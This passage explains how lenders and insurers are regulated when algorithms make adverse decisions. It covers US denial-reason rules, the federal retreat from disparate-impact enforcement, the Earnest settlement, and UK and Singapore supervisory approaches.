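American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in 2022 that having an algorithm too complex to explain does not excuse a lender from these requirements.

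Choosing the reasons to give for a denial is not straightforward, even with a simple table of points. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 150 | 190 |
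| Share of available credit in use | 150 | 160 | 175 |
| Length of credit history | 80 | 130 | 135 |

Her largest shortfall compared with people who barely passed is 50 points, on the length of her credit history. Compared with all applicants, it is 70 points, on payment history. The commentary accepts either method. The first is probably more useful to her because it shows what separates her from somebody who got the loan.

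A machine-learning model has no fixed number of points for each factor, so lenders use methods such as Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision. These estimates depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Work by Blattner and colleagues suggests that a list of the main reasons for a decision may also miss a small, unjustified penalty.

The duty to explain a refusal applies to people as well as algorithms. If an applicant's credit score is high enough but a loan officer refuses her, the letter must give the officer's actual reasons. An officer who has only a bad feeling about her will struggle to write it. This may discourage harmful overrides, though it could also discourage a few good ones based on impressions that are hard to put into words.

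Colorado has adopted rules that would let people respond to the reasons they are given for an adverse decision. The rules implement a general 2026 law on automated decisions, separate from the state's insurance law. People could ask to see and correct the personal data behind the decision, and request meaningful human review where commercially reasonable. A firm that refused would have to support its refusal with specific evidence. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

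### Unequal effects after the federal changes

A lender can give every applicant accurate reasons and still approve one group much less often than another. For decades, federal regulators held that such a disparity could break the law even if the lender had not intended it, a principle called disparate impact.

The bank in the earlier example raised its profit to $75,000 by using records of unpaid utility bills, but this cut group B's approval rate from 60% to 48%. Under the disparate-impact approach, a supervisor would ask whether the bank had a good business reason for using the records, and then whether another model could do nearly as well with a smaller gap between the groups' approval rates. If another model earned $72,000 and approved 56% of group B, the bank would have to explain why it did not use that model.

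The federal government has largely abandoned this approach. An executive order of April 2025 required agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for them. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to write into Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unequal effects by themselves. It adopted the rule in April 2026, effective in July.

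Under that rule, the bank does not have to search for the other model. It would still break the law if it had deliberately used utility bills as a stand-in for race. Intent is hard to prove when a computer has selected the variables from hundreds of candidates because they predicted default.

Despite the change, lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. States also have their own laws, and a court could read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently from the CFPB. Because federal examiners no longer look for unequal effects, oversight depends more on state officials, private lawsuits and the lenders themselves.

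### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The state's attorney general had alleged that the company failed to test its models for unequal effects and that its lending harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and some immigrants. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

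One allegation concerned the model's use of the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and perfect payment record, but 4% of former students defaulted at the first nurse's college and 14% at the second's. The model would give the second nurse a lower score because other people had defaulted. The variable might well make predictions more accurate on average, and an underwriter would see nothing wrong in either file.

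The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. A validator could find that rule by reading the code, without any statistics.

The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff, which, if true, weakens the case for relying on human judgement. If the company later adds a reviewer who judges applicants in the same way, the reviewer will agree with the model, and their agreement will look like evidence that both are right.

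The settlement required Earnest to set up a system for governing its models, test them for unfair effects and report to the attorney general. These duties address the models directly but bind only Earnest, and the settlement does not measure how many applicants the company would have treated differently.

### Britain and Singapore

British regulators rely mainly on rules that were not written for AI. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, a financial firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether it does, including whether some groups get worse outcomes than others. A lender cannot meet this duty just by having a person review decisions. If customers who struggle with English keep getting unsuitable loans, that counts against the lender whether an algorithm or an employee approved them.

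The Duty is easier to apply to borrowers than to people a lender refused. A refusal can be a good outcome for someone who could not have repaid, but the lender rarely finds out which of the people it refused those were.

The senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. When the firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the executive in charge of that area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. She can change a model, a sales target or the time allowed for each file, which a reviewer usually cannot do. What counts as reasonable is uncertain when a supplier will not explain its model. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened with AI, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for practical guidance on both regimes by the end of the year.

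The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI. In January 2026 it opened the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to advise its board on how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review's recommendations would not bind firms until the FCA acted on them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it regulates. Under the draft, each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls, including testing, monitoring and human oversight.

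A reliance rating could be useful if firms base it on what their staff do. If a bank's officer has approved a model's last 5,000 recommendations unchanged, the bank should rate its reliance nearly as high as if the decisions were fully automated, unless it can show that the officer read the files and agreed for good reasons.

### Evidence that supervision changes decisions

These rules are not evidence that firms changed their models or that applicants got better decisions. The insurance pilot mainly tested the questions. Coverager reports that some states used them in planned examinations, others sent them as a separate questionnaire, and states could change or add questions. That flexibility helped regulators find unclear wording, but it makes the insurers' answers hard to compare. By July 2026 some states had not yet sent any inquiries, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026).

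A regulator who used the questions in the pilot called the process effective and credited the states' collaboration. This feedback is useful, but it doesn't show whether wrongful denials fell.

States issued the insurance bulletin at different times, and about half have not issued it. Researchers could therefore measure its effects by comparing how insurers' decisions changed in states that issued it with how they changed over the same period in states that did not. They could track, for example, the share of denials that independent experts find to be wrong.

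Large insurers make it harder to compare states that have the bulletin with states that don't. A company that operates in forty states may use the same model and controls in all of them. If it improved its validation because of the bulletin, customers in states without the bulletin would benefit too, and the comparison would show little or no effect. Studying small insurers that operate in a single state would avoid this problem, though they may use AI differently from large ones.

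Researchers could also compare banks just above the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 with banks just below it. Few banks are close to the threshold, so they could detect only a large effect. Some of the smaller banks may also keep following the old guidance, because they already have the staff and procedures for it.
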